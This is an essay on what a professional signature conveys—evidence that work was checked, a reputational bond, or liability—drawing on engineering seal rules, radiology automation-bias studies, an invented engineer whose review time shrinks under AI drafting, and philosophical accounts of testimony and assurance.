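# What a professional signature conveys: evidence, reputation or liability

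## What signing a piece of professional work does

Structural engineers stamp a seal on their drawings, pathologists sign reports on tissue samples, auditors sign opinions on company accounts and solicitors sign letters of advice. A professional signature is the act of putting one's name to a piece of work, as someone with a recognised qualification, to declare it fit for other people to use. The mark can be ink, an embossed seal, a typed name or a click on a screen. The signer is the person who signs, even if someone or something else drafted the work. A reader is anyone who relies on the work, including people the signer has never heard of, such as a family that buys a building twenty years after an engineer sealed the drawings.

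This definition doesn't specify whether a signature gives the reader evidence that the work is right, some power over the signer's reputation, or someone to sue. The difference matters a good deal when one person signs thousands of documents, but little when a careful person reads and signs just one, because that signature provides all three.

Lawyers have long catalogued the functions of signatures in general. UNCITRAL's *Promoting confidence in electronic commerce* (2009), a study by the United Nations body for trade law, lists three main functions of a signature on paper: it identifies the signatory, gives certainty that this person took part in the signing, and associates the person with the content. That association can show, among other things, an intent to be bound by a contract, to endorse authorship of a text, or to associate oneself with a document that someone else wrote. In *Electronic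 Evidence and Electronic Signatures*, Mason (2021) treats a signature chiefly as evidence that the signatory "approves and adopts the contents", and lists identity among the secondary functions. Mason also describes a cautionary function, in which the formality of signing prompts people to take care before they commit themselves, and a protective function, in which the recipient can assume that the signatory gave the document full attention, though that assumption is doubtful when someone signs documents in volume.

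### Identity, cryptography, authorship and approval

Proof of identity is different from a professional signature, though the two are easily confused. A passport check can establish who a person is without committing that person to any view about a roof truss. A firm can also mislead readers about whether a professional approved the work. In a case heard in January 2026, Oklahoma's engineering board concluded that a firm without a current licence had falsely presented plans to clients and permitting authorities as prepared, reviewed and approved under an engineer's lawful supervision. An engineer who had left the firm in 2023 told the board that the plans were not his work and that he had not authorised them.

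Cryptographic signing causes more confusion, because engineers and lawyers often use "digital signature" for any signature on a screen. Mason explains that, in the technical sense, it is data attached to a file that lets the recipient prove where the file came from and that nobody has altered it. Software reduces the document to a short fingerprint and transforms the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether the result matches the document. The calculation doesn't test whether the beam is strong enough or whether anyone opened the file. A script with access to the key could sign a year's output overnight. Engineers may use cryptography to apply a professional signature and protect the mark, but the professional act is whatever the engineer did before applying it. *Position Statement No. 10-0061* (2018), from the National Society of Professional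 Engineers (NSPE) in the United States, treats digital, wet and imprint seals alike.

A signer does not have to be the author. Juniors and drafting staff have always produced much of what senior engineers sign. The New Mexico Administrative Code allows engineers in charge of the work to seal plans and reports that they did not personally prepare. The NSPE's ethics board revised an earlier ruling so as not to "impose an impossible standard upon practice", and accepted that engineers may seal other people's plans if they have checked them.

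AI widens the gap between author and signer. In *Did I write this blog post?* (Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, 2026), an actuary published an essay on authorship, then disclosed that ChatGPT had written every word from two short prompts. The essay ended by suggesting that the author is now whoever takes responsibility for the words. The actuary disagreed, answering "Definitely not" to the question of being the author, but still accepted responsibility. *ClawXiv* (Kornai, 2026) proposes an archive for research that people and AI systems write together. It similarly divides the file itself into one layer for the AI draft and separately signed layers for human editing. Kornai argues that a language model cannot be held accountable because it has no continuous identity from one session to the next, so accountability falls on the operator who holds the signing key.

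Approval is the closest term, but it is too broad. A customer who signs an order form approves its terms, and is usually legally bound by them even without having read them, but does not vouch that they are accurate or wise. Even an expert's approval can fall short of a professional signature. The Texas Administrative Code's *Sealing Procedures* does not require a licensed engineer in public employment to seal a review of someone else's plans for compliance with the regulations. The city's engineer may approve the plans, but they carry the seal of the engineer responsible for the design.

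### What the notary, the engineer and the pathologist attest

An attestation is a formal statement, made by signing, that something is true or has been done. Professions differ in what their members attest, and notaries attest the least. A 2014 statute requires California notaries to put a boxed notice at the top of the certificates they complete. Under the wording published by the California Secretary of State, the notary verifies only the identity of the person who signed the document, and "not the truthfulness, accuracy, or validity of that document". A notary can therefore certify the signature on a deed full of false statements and still do the job properly.

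Under the Texas Administrative Code, the purpose of an engineer's seal is to assure the user that the named engineer performed or directly supervised the work, and engineers take full professional responsibility for what they seal. A Minnesota rule describes the signer as the person whose "professional skill and judgment are embodied in the document" and who assumes responsibility for its accuracy and adequacy. On a literal reading, an engineer who seals a drawing in Texas attests to how the design was produced and who is responsible for it, which is slightly less than attesting that it is correct. Readers infer that the design is probably sound because a qualified engineer controlled it, which is reasonable as long as such control tends to produce sound designs.

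A pathologist signs a finding, for instance that a piece of tissue is malignant. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard* for histopathology (the study of tissue under the microscope) requires a qualified person to sign each tissue report. If the signature is electronic, the person who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis must authorise it, so an equally qualified colleague who has not looked at the slide cannot. Engineers, by contrast, may seal what others drew under their supervision.

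### Three candidate functions

The first possibility is that a signature provides epistemic warrant, a good reason to believe what the work says. It does this if signers usually check what they sign and their checks find errors, since a signed report is then more likely to be right than an unsigned one.

A signature may also work as a reputational bond, meaning that the signer risks losing future income if the work turns out bad. A reader who knows no engineering can still reason that someone with a practice to protect would not sign doubtful calculations.

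Signing also makes the signer liable for the work. A client can sue them over it, a court can fine them, or a licensing board can discipline them. The reader gains someone to hold to account, and perhaps compensation, whether or not it was reasonable to believe the report.

In an ordinary careful practice the three support each other, since the fear of a lawsuit or of losing clients is a motive for checking. They are nevertheless separable. Suppose that a competent engineer whose name nobody will ever learn recalculates every beam in a report and finds no mistake. A reader who knows that this happened has good reason to trust the report, and has nobody to sue. (The reader does need some other grounds for believing that the check took place and that the checker was competent, which is a service that a named and licensed signer normally provides.)

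An insurer can guarantee to pay for the damage if the building fails without anyone at the company reading the report or forming an opinion about it. The insurer only needs to know roughly how often buildings of this type fail, so that it can charge accordingly. The price therefore reflects the failure rate for the whole class of buildings, but the owner learns nothing from the guarantee about the calculations in this particular report. The people inside also want the building to stay up, and a payment after it fails can't ensure that. Liability can also remain when an engineer has little reputation at stake. An engineer who retires next week has almost no future fees to lose but is still answerable for last week's drawings.

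### Why the question is pressing now

AI systems now write a growing share of what professionals sign. Solicitors Journal's *AI in Law* (2026) describes AI as routine in drafting, research, contract analysis and case preparation, but insists that "the solicitor's signature cannot be delegated". The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reports a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses. Raybon, the executive director of Florida's engineering board, notes in *Regulation in the AI Era* that AI tools can perform load calculations, and asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" what an algorithm produced.

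A draft that took a junior engineer a week may now take minutes, but the time qualified people have to review drafts has not grown to match. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of documents that need review in a period, L is the reviewer's time per document at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer's available time. Once V × L exceeds C, reviewers must leave some documents unread or read each one less thoroughly. Institutions may be slow to notice, because the errors they learn about are the ones reviewers catch.

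Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, but there is evidence for the mechanism behind it. Patent examiners whose promotions leave them fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are on average less likely to be valid. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by 2.6 years on Naito's figures. Better drafting models also help by making errors rarer, but Naito points out that reviewers check less when errors are rare and become disproportionately likely to miss the ones that remain.

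Reading a piece of work may also reveal fewer of its flaws than it used to. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a study of what scientific journals certify when AI makes papers easy to produce, reports that reviewers working from the text alone struggle to tell flawed drafts from corrected ones. When people calculate carelessly, their writing is often careless too, which can alert a reviewer, but a machine draft can be fluent even when its calculations are wrong.

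Naito's argument applies most directly to bodies that must accept whatever is submitted, such as patent offices and courts. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, a surge that the trade press linked to AI drafting. Professionals in private practice have some choice over how many documents they sign. A private engineer can turn work away, but faces pressure from employers and competitors. Solicitors Journal describes similar pressure on lawyers, who risk sanctions and negligence claims if they use AI without thorough checks, but risk falling behind on efficiency and client expectations if they avoid it.

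NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a case considered by its ethics board, describes an engineer who used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and the design documents for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client was broadly satisfied with the report but found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations. The board found no fault with the checking of the report, though it objected on other grounds, including the upload of the client's private information. It judged the handling of the plans unethical. Because a seal looks the same after either kind of review, it doesn't show a client how carefully the work was checked.

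### An invented engineer

In this invented example, a structural engineer has 1,000 hours a year to review reports drafted by an AI system. The engineer can sign 1,000 reports after checking each for an hour, or 20,000 after checking each for three minutes. Five per cent of the drafts contain a serious error, meaning one that could make the structure unsafe. The catch rate, which is the share of serious errors the engineer finds before signing, is 90 per cent for the one-hour check and 10 per cent for the three-minute check.

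| | One-hour check | Three-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Reports signed in a year | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Hours of review in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drafts with a serious error | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |

The engineer corrects every error that a check finds and never introduces a new one. In both cases, the engineer works the same number of hours and the signature looks the same. A reader who has only the signed report cannot tell how long the engineer spent on it.

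Real licensing boards might object to both practices. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* says that an engineer who only reviews documents after they are prepared, and takes no part in developing the design, lacks the control over the work that a seal requires. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors goes further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), expecting the engineer to be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. An engineer with three minutes per report could hardly show that they had met either requirement for 20,000 reports. The example sets aside whether the practices would be permitted, to isolate what readers receive when the time behind each signature shrinks from an hour to three minutes.

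## The signature as evidence that the work was checked

On the evidential account, a signature gives a reader reason to believe that work is correct only to the extent that signed work is more likely to be correct than unsigned work. Similarly, a positive medical test is evidence of a disease only if people with the disease test positive more often than people without it. If an engineer signs sound and unsound reports equally readily, the signature gives the reader no reason to believe a report. The reader may still have other reasons to believe it, such as knowing that the drafting software seldom makes mistakes.

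Readers can rarely measure this correlation. A family buying a flat cannot recalculate the beams and is not given a record of the engineer's past mistakes, so they rely on the engineer's word and whatever they know about engineers. Philosophers use the term testimony for what people learn from someone else's word, and they disagree about what a hearer needs in order to believe it reasonably.

### Trusting a signer whose work the reader cannot judge

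Reductionists, who trace their view back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Those reasons must ultimately rest on what the hearer has seen, remembers or can infer, not on more testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes global from local reductionism. Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists want evidence about the particular speaker, subject and occasion.

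Evidence about signatures in general would not help the family much, since a notary and a pathologist attest to such different things. Local evidence would help more. The family might know that the engineer's earlier buildings are still standing, or that the state licenses engineers only after examinations. A strict reductionist would not let them stop at the licence, because it is itself the licensing board's testimony about the engineer. Critics of global reductionism similarly object that if a hearer confirms Alice's reliability by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, the chain either comes back to Alice or never ends. Critics of the local version point out that a traveller in a new country reasonably believes a stranger's directions while knowing almost nothing about the stranger. One reply is that the traveller can still draw on the context. The family can do the same, since they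 can see that most buildings in the street have stood for decades.

Anti-reductionists, whose view goes back to Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what someone says unless there is a reason to doubt it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, quotes the philosopher Tyler Burge's version, which is that people may accept any intelligible statement presented as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". This explains how three-year-olds can learn from their parents without first checking whether their parents are reliable. Opponents object that it would also permit readers to believe an anonymous blogger they know nothing about.

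An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry with the same title states the presumption as a default rule for simple exchanges, such as asking the time or the way to a petrol station. It deliberately excludes experts and people whose profession demands accuracy, since a hearer who knows this about a speaker has more to go on than the speaker's word. A professional signature nearly always supplies such facts, so readers of signed work seldom have to rely on the presumption alone.

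The two camps agree that a reader who finds out how the engineer works has less reason to trust the signature. Goldman imagines someone listening with closed eyes as a stranger names the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on opening their eyes and seeing that the stranger is blindfolded. A reader who learns that the invented engineer signed 20,000 reports in 1,000 hours is in a similar position, although the engineer may have had time to check a little of each report.

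Anti-reductionists and reductionists differ over a reader who never finds out that the engineer spent only three minutes checking the work. Anti-reductionists would allow this reader to believe the engineer. Some of them add that hearers must stay alert to warning signs, but the seal gives no warning because it looks the same after a three-minute check as after a longer one. Reductionists would ask what evidence the reader has about signers, and evidence from before AI drafting may reflect a practice that no longer exists.

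Reliabilists judge a belief by how reliable the process behind it is. Those who count the speaker's side of the process can conclude that when two readers have the same knowledge and identical-looking reports, only the one whose engineer spent an hour checking the work has a justified belief. Critics find this hard to accept. In one of their examples, a driver hears about traffic on one road from Rebecca, who is reliable, and on another from Umar, who is not. The driver cannot tell which of them is reliable, so it seems odd that the driver would be justified in believing only Rebecca.

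The dispute is mainly about when a reader believes reasonably, which is a different matter from what the signature contributes. Someone can be entirely reasonable in believing a signed report and still have learned nothing from the signature, because the engineer would have signed a bad report too. (Philosophers who think that a speaker's assurance supports belief without being evidence would object to putting it this way.)

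### What a novice can go on

Goldman asks how a novice who cannot judge a subject can choose between two experts who disagree about it. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in an expert as necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman answers that a novice can still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. On the evidential account, a signature is useful in this way, as a visible sign of reasoning that the reader cannot follow.

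Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The arguments are of little direct use to the family, who can't tell whether the calculations are right. Watching a debate would help, since an expert who rebuts an opponent's every point probably knows more, but normally no opposing expert is there to challenge a signed report. Goldman also warns that a smooth performance can reflect coaching instead of knowledge. Fluent prose in an AI draft is poor evidence for much the same reason.

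Credentials show what an engineer can do, but not how long the engineer spent on a particular report. An engineer paid for each signature also has an interest in signing quickly. To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites an analysis of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

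Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because some claims that only experts can assess today become easy to check later. Only a specialist can now work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. The course of a disease can show within months whether a pathologist's diagnosis was right, but a beam that is too weak for its design load may hold for thirty years because the heavy snow never comes. A record that an engineer built on hour-long checks is also a poor guide to their work after a switch to three-minute ones.

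Goldman's treatment of agreement fits AI drafts most closely. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a hundred followers add nothing to the guru's own word. Goldman shows why with Bayesian reasoning, in which the strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that X asserts a claim H, and Y then agrees. Y's agreement adds support for H only if this ratio is greater than 1:

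P(Y agrees, given that X asserts H and H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X asserts H and H is false)

If the ratio is exactly 1, Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Someone who agrees with 40 per cent of X's true claims and 40 per cent of X's false ones is such a reflector, and adds as little as someone who agrees with all of them.

Goldman had human experts in mind, but the ratio applies equally well when X is an AI draft and Y is the engineer. In the invented example, a sound draft always passes either check unchanged. A flawed draft passes the one-hour check 10 per cent of the time, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. It passes the three-minute check 90 per cent of the time, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. For somebody who signs everything unread, the ratio is exactly 1.

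To raise the ratio, the signer has to do more than follow the draft's reasoning to its conclusion. One way is to work out the loads independently. Goldman also allows for a checker who starts from the other person's reasoning, considers objections that person never raised, and agrees only after answering them.

### How many errors are left

The engineer in the example repairs each error found and then signs, so the reader receives the corrected version. The share of signed documents that still contain a serious error is the residual error:

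residual error = share of drafts with a serious error × (1 − catch rate)

An hour's check cuts the reader's risk of getting a bad report by 90 per cent, from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which means 5 bad reports among the 1,000 signed in a year. A three-minute check cuts the risk by 10 per cent, to 4.5 per cent, which means 900 bad reports among 20,000.

A reader who can't tell which kind of check lies behind a signature faces a higher risk of error than the average of 0.5 and 4.5 per cent. If a town has two such engineers, one using each check, they sign 21,000 reports a year between them, of which 905 contain a serious error. A signed report picked at random therefore has a 4.3 per cent chance of containing one. The hasty engineer signs twenty times as many reports as the other, so that engineer's error rate largely determines how far a signature in that town can be relied on.

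The short check still removes 100 serious errors over the year, while the long check removes only 45. If builders are going to use all 20,000 reports whether or not they are checked, checking each for three minutes leaves 900 bad ones, while checking 1,000 carefully and ignoring the rest leaves 955. On these invented figures, the short check is the better use of the engineer's time as long as it catches more than 4.5 per cent of errors. But readers may assume that the engineer spent an hour on a report signed after three minutes, and drop precautions they would otherwise have kept, such as asking a second engineer.

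Now suppose that the drafting system improves and only 0.5 per cent of its drafts contain a serious error.

| Residual error | No check | One-hour check | Three-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with 5% error | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Drafts with 0.5% error | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.45% |

Reports signed after three minutes are now slightly more reliable than the old reports signed after an hour, but a reader's reason to believe them comes almost entirely from the software. Without any check, 100 of the year's 20,000 reports would be bad. With the three-minute check, 90 are, so the check behind the signature catches one bad report for every 2,000 signed. The benefit may be even smaller, since this assumes that the catch rate stays at 10 per cent, and reviewers tend to check less when errors are rare.

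The signature might still be evidence that a competent person chose good software, which could be valuable in a market with many bad systems. But this would be evidence about the choice of tool, and the engineer could provide it once for the whole year without opening any reports. This evidence also depends on somebody having established the 0.5 per cent figure, which requires carefully checking at least a sample of drafts.

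### Catch rates in experiments

The catch rates of 90 and 10 per cent are made up. Real figures for professionals reviewing machine output come mostly from radiology, and they vary widely.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this bias. According to the review, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced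 radiologists rated 45.5 per cent correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8 per cent and inexperienced ones 19.8 per cent.

These percentages are close to catch rates, because a radiologist who gave the right rating had overruled a wrong suggestion. If the invented engineer caught errors at the same rate as the very experienced radiologists, the residual error would be 2.7 per cent, and at the inexperienced radiologists' rate, 4.0 per cent. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the AI product was simulated, mammograms differ from structural reports, and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than in the engineer's drafts.

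Experience gave better protection in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. False markings cut the share of scans rated as unremarkable from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 60.0 to 46.7 per cent among moderately experienced readers. The share stayed at 63.3 per cent among very experienced readers. Each figure is based on only 30 readings, and other experiments suggest that experience does not protect reliably. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes clinicians, including experts, who followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

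Wrong advice from people is similarly misleading. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate under either label. A senior engineer reviewing a junior's mistaken drawing has presumably always faced the same difficulty. The paper also mentions an older finding that incorrect prompts from detection software led readers to miss cancers they had identified correctly without help, which is relevant to any check that begins with a draft.

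Radiologists do much better when finding errors is the whole task. For *RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating radiology reports, researchers planted errors in some reports and had four board-certified radiologists mark any errors, with two reading each report. The radiologists did not know how many to expect. They logged an average of 2.7 errors per reading in reports with three or four planted errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. If most of the logged errors were planted ones, the radiologists found between 60 and 90 per cent of those planted. They raised few false alarms, logging 3 errors in 32 readings of reports with none planted.

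| | Share of errors found | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, one-hour check | 90% | Invented |
| Engineer, three-minute check | 10% | Invented |
| Radiologists with wrong AI suggestions | 20–46%, rising with experience | Measured, 27 readers |
| Radiologists marking planted errors | Roughly 60–90% | Inferred from error counts, 4 readers |

The tasks differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap comes from the instruction to look for errors. Still, a professional reviewing many plausible drafts is probably closer to the radiologists with the AI suggestions, who had to give a rating and had been shown an answer that looked helpful.

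In *RadMatch*, the researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71 per cent of the invented findings insignificant. A catch rate for serious errors therefore depends on who decides which errors are serious.

The 5 per cent error rate for drafts is also invented, but it is close to some estimates for human work. *RadCLARE*, a study of automated error detection, gives an average daily error rate of 3 to 5 per cent for radiology reports in the United States. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), which used a stricter count that included trivial errors as well as critical ones, radiologists found sentences that needed correcting in 11.0 per cent of reports by other radiologists and 12.3 per cent of AI drafts. In a large chest X-ray study summarised in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large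 Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026), evaluators accepted 70.5 per cent of AI reports and 73.3 per cent of radiologists' reports. At least for this kind of work, readers can't assume that a human draft was much safer to sign unread.

Research on AI-drafted replies to patients mostly measures how much doctors edit the drafts, which is easier to record than the errors they miss. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they sent. The usual measures were message length and the amount of text changed. Neither would reveal that a doctor had rewritten the greeting but overlooked a wrong dose.

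The time savings from AI drafting are small or uncertain. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that, in a study of more than 55,000 patient messages, clinicians used the available drafts about 20 per cent of the time and response times improved by 7 per cent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that, because of errors and superfluous details, physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing the message themselves. If that holds for other professions, much of the time saved by AI drafting comes from checking less thoroughly.

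There is less evidence about time pressure and volume. The mammogram and aneurysm experiments compared readers by experience, but did not compare spending an hour per case with spending three minutes. The hurried patent examiners are still the closest real counterpart to the invented engineer. *Source-Dependent Deference* summarises research indicating that automation bias grows as the machine's answer becomes more complex to check. That is worrying for structural reports, where a single figure may depend on a dozen earlier ones.

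### Looking for traces of a check

Since readers can't see the catch rate, they look for other signs that somebody checked. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 knowledge workers at Microsoft for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* and included an open question about good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. About 990 people answered it, judging by the reported percentages, and 630 of them (63.6 per cent) treated reading and verifying the material as the minimum a sender owes before passing it on. Some respondents (216) said the sender should also understand the work well enough to explain it and answer for it.

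Recipients often have to guess whether the sender has done any of this. In 149 answers (15.0 per cent), Choudhuri and colleagues found what they call "the forensics of care", in which recipients search a document for evidence that a person reviewed it. About half of these respondents complained of plainly unreviewed output, and the rest pointed to stock phrasing and formatting. One said that long dashes left in a message sometimes made them distrust its information.

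By Goldman's ratio, these clues are evidence of unchecked work only if they appear more often in unchecked work than in checked work. They probably do, but they are weak evidence about accuracy. One engineer might verify every number and leave the AI's prose unedited, while another might ask the AI for a more natural style and verify nothing. Some respondents had noticed this problem, including one who described polished drafts whose confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics.

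Respondents also did not always count a second pass by an AI as a review. One complained of colleagues who "don't review my code and just do a generic AI review", which the respondent could have run without them. The objection holds if the second system tends to make the same mistakes as the first, because its approval then adds little. A system that tends to make different mistakes would be a real check.

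A more direct solution, which 48 respondents asked for, is for senders to state what they checked. Another 14 were annoyed by messages that only warned them to verify the content, because they saw this as handing them the sender's job. All of this evidence comes from one technology company and covers what people say they want, not how they act. Colleagues can also ask the sender in person, unlike the family with a twenty-year-old drawing.

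### Whether the signer must believe or understand the work

Suppose the one-hour engineer catches 90 per cent of serious errors by following a sound procedure, but privately thinks the design code is nonsense and believes none of the conclusions. On the evidential account, this disbelief does not make the signature any weaker as evidence. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey defends a similar conclusion with a much-discussed example. Stella, a creationist schoolteacher, has read the relevant textbooks but does not believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She teaches her class that it did, and the children believe her. Lackey argues that the children come to know this, although Stella does not know it because she doesn't believe it.

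The example challenges the view that testimony can only pass on knowledge the speaker already has. Lackey concludes that hearers learn from a speaker's words, not from the speaker's beliefs. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* contrasts this position with the dominant "belief view" of testimony. Zimmerman (2008), reviewing Lackey's book in *Learning from Words*, finds the argument successful, provided that the words are reliable. Others reply that somebody earlier in the chain, such as the textbook's author, has the knowledge. With an AI draft, there may be no such person unless the engineer's own check supplies the knowledge.

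Stella's reliability comes entirely from the textbook. If she would repeat whatever it said, true or false, she is a non-discriminating reflector of it, and a pupil who had already read the book would gain no further evidence from hearing her agree. The three-minute engineer with the improved software is in nearly the same position. Readers can learn true things from the signed reports, as the children do from Stella, but the engineer's signature gives them almost no further evidence.

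Whether signers must understand the work is a harder question, which another of Lackey's examples illustrates. Matilda, an experienced oncologist, tells a patient that he has cancer, which she knows only because someone else told her. Lackey thinks she should not have said it, even though she knows it is true. *Knowledge and Assertion*, a critique of Lackey's argument, quotes her list of what an expert may owe the patient before saying such a thing, including "having reviewed the test results firsthand" and knowing the size and nature of the cancer. Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, argue that such an expert lacks a type of understanding, not knowledge. *Expert assertion and knowledge* rejects Lackey's verdict, arguing that science divides its labour, so experts constantly and unavoidably assert things they know only second-hand.

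The critics are right that if whoever read the tests is reliable, the patient has good reason to believe the diagnosis, and Matilda's ignorance of the details doesn't weaken that reason. But patients usually also want to know how far the disease has spread and why one treatment is better than another, and Matilda can't tell them. Understanding also affects how many errors a check catches. An engineer who knows how the loads travel down to the foundations can notice a correctly sized beam in the wrong place, which someone comparing figures against a checklist would probably miss. A signer without that understanding can still sign reliable work if a competent colleague or a well-tested program has checked it. The reader's evidence is then that other check, and the signature helps only if it reliably indicates that the check took place.

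## The signature as giving one's word

A family whose roof sags after an engineer signed it off will probably feel let down as well as misinformed. They can say "You told us it was safe" to the engineer, but it would be odd to say that to a faulty smoke alarm. If the signature was only evidence, the engineer was just a source of information that proved unreliable, and the complaint is hard to explain. Supporters of the assurance view explain it by saying that the engineer gave their word that the roof was safe and invited the family to rely on it. They also think that this act gave the family a reason other than evidence to believe the report.

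*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) traces the idea to J. L. Austin, who compared saying "I know" to making a promise. People who accept a promise can plan around it, and people who hear "I know" from someone can claim to know too, "at second hand". Austin added that a speaker who says "I know" lightly "may be responsible for getting you into trouble". Angus Ross defended a similar account of testimony in 1986, and Richard Moran developed it in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) and a later book.

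### Moran's argument

Moran's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who tells another person something freely takes responsibility for its truth.
2. Ordinary evidence supports a conclusion whatever anyone intends.
3. A telling gives the hearer its special reason to believe only because the speaker chose to take that responsibility.
4. The reason that a telling gives is therefore of a different kind from ordinary evidence.

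In *Telling as Joint Action*, Lawlor (2019) quotes Moran's description of the speaker as "a kind of guarantor", whose responsibility "only makes sense as consciously assumed". The philosopher Peter Graham, reviewing Moran's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that by taking on this responsibility, the speaker openly gives the hearer a right to complain if the claim is false or the speaker can't give reasons for it.

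A signature fits this description better than most conversation does. An engineer decides whether to seal a drawing, knows that sealing it means taking responsibility, and expects readers to know this too. Many written statements involve no such commitment. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, gives the example of a student's exam answer, which nobody is supposed to rely on, however confident the student is. A junior engineer's draft has much the same status until somebody signs it.

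A photograph of a cracked beam, by contrast, is evidence of the crack even if the photographer was trying to capture the window and never noticed the crack. *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, a reply to Moran, discusses a similar example he takes from the film *Blow-Up*. Deliberate behaviour can also be evidence without telling anyone anything. In an example of Kant's, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with no plan to travel packs a suitcase in front of you. This is misleading evidence of a journey, but the person hasn't told you there will be one. Similarly, an engineer who moves into the flat beneath a doubtful beam gives the neighbours evidence that the beam is safe. If the beam fails, they can't complain that the engineer told them it was safe.

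An engineer can choose whether to give their word about a beam, but not whether a photograph of it shows a crack. Moran concludes that readers who rely on a signature depend on the signer's free choice in a way that people who rely on a photograph don't depend on the photographer's.

Moran argues that a telling can't simply be one more piece of evidence. He points out that people discount a footprint or a cigarette butt once they learn that somebody planted it to make them believe something. Speakers always produce their words on purpose, usually to make someone believe something, and signers apply their seals for the same reason. If a seal were only evidence, readers ought to be as suspicious of it as of the planted footprint, but they would trust it less if it had landed on the drawing by accident.

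This is the weakest part of the argument. Graham replies that a planted footprint is bad evidence because of why people plant footprints, and that evidence produced for the audience's benefit can be good. Keren (2012), in *On the alleged perversity of the evidential view of testimony*, also finds no reason to think that being deliberate makes testimony worse evidence. An engineer who loads a floor with water tanks in front of a client is producing evidence to convince the client, and if the floor holds, the evidence is excellent.

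Nickel describes another argument for the assurance view, based on the practice of passing the buck. If a lender questions the family's belief that the roof is sound, the family can refer the lender to the engineer instead of defending the calculations themselves. On the evidential account, the family would have weighed the signature as evidence, so defending their conclusion would seem to be their job. People do use signed work this way, but the practice may only settle who has to answer the lender, not whether the family's belief was likely to be true.

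Some of the disagreement is about the word "evidence". Vermaire (2020), in *Retraction and Testimonial Justification*, notes that Ross and Moran reserve it for things whose significance does not depend on anyone's intentions or authority. Most philosophers who count testimony as evidence use the word more broadly. Graham is willing to call an assurance a distinctive kind of evidence. Moran's argument does establish that a signature can create a relationship between signer and reader that a photograph can't.

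### Signing without caring whether it is true

Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. If a woman tells a man that it is noon and he doesn't treat this as any reason to believe it, he has declined her invitation, and she can reasonably feel slighted. She has no such grievance if he only doubts her watch because he saw her bang it against a lamp-post. By the same reasoning, a client who distrusts drafting software does not slight the engineer who uses it, unless the engineer claims to have checked its output.

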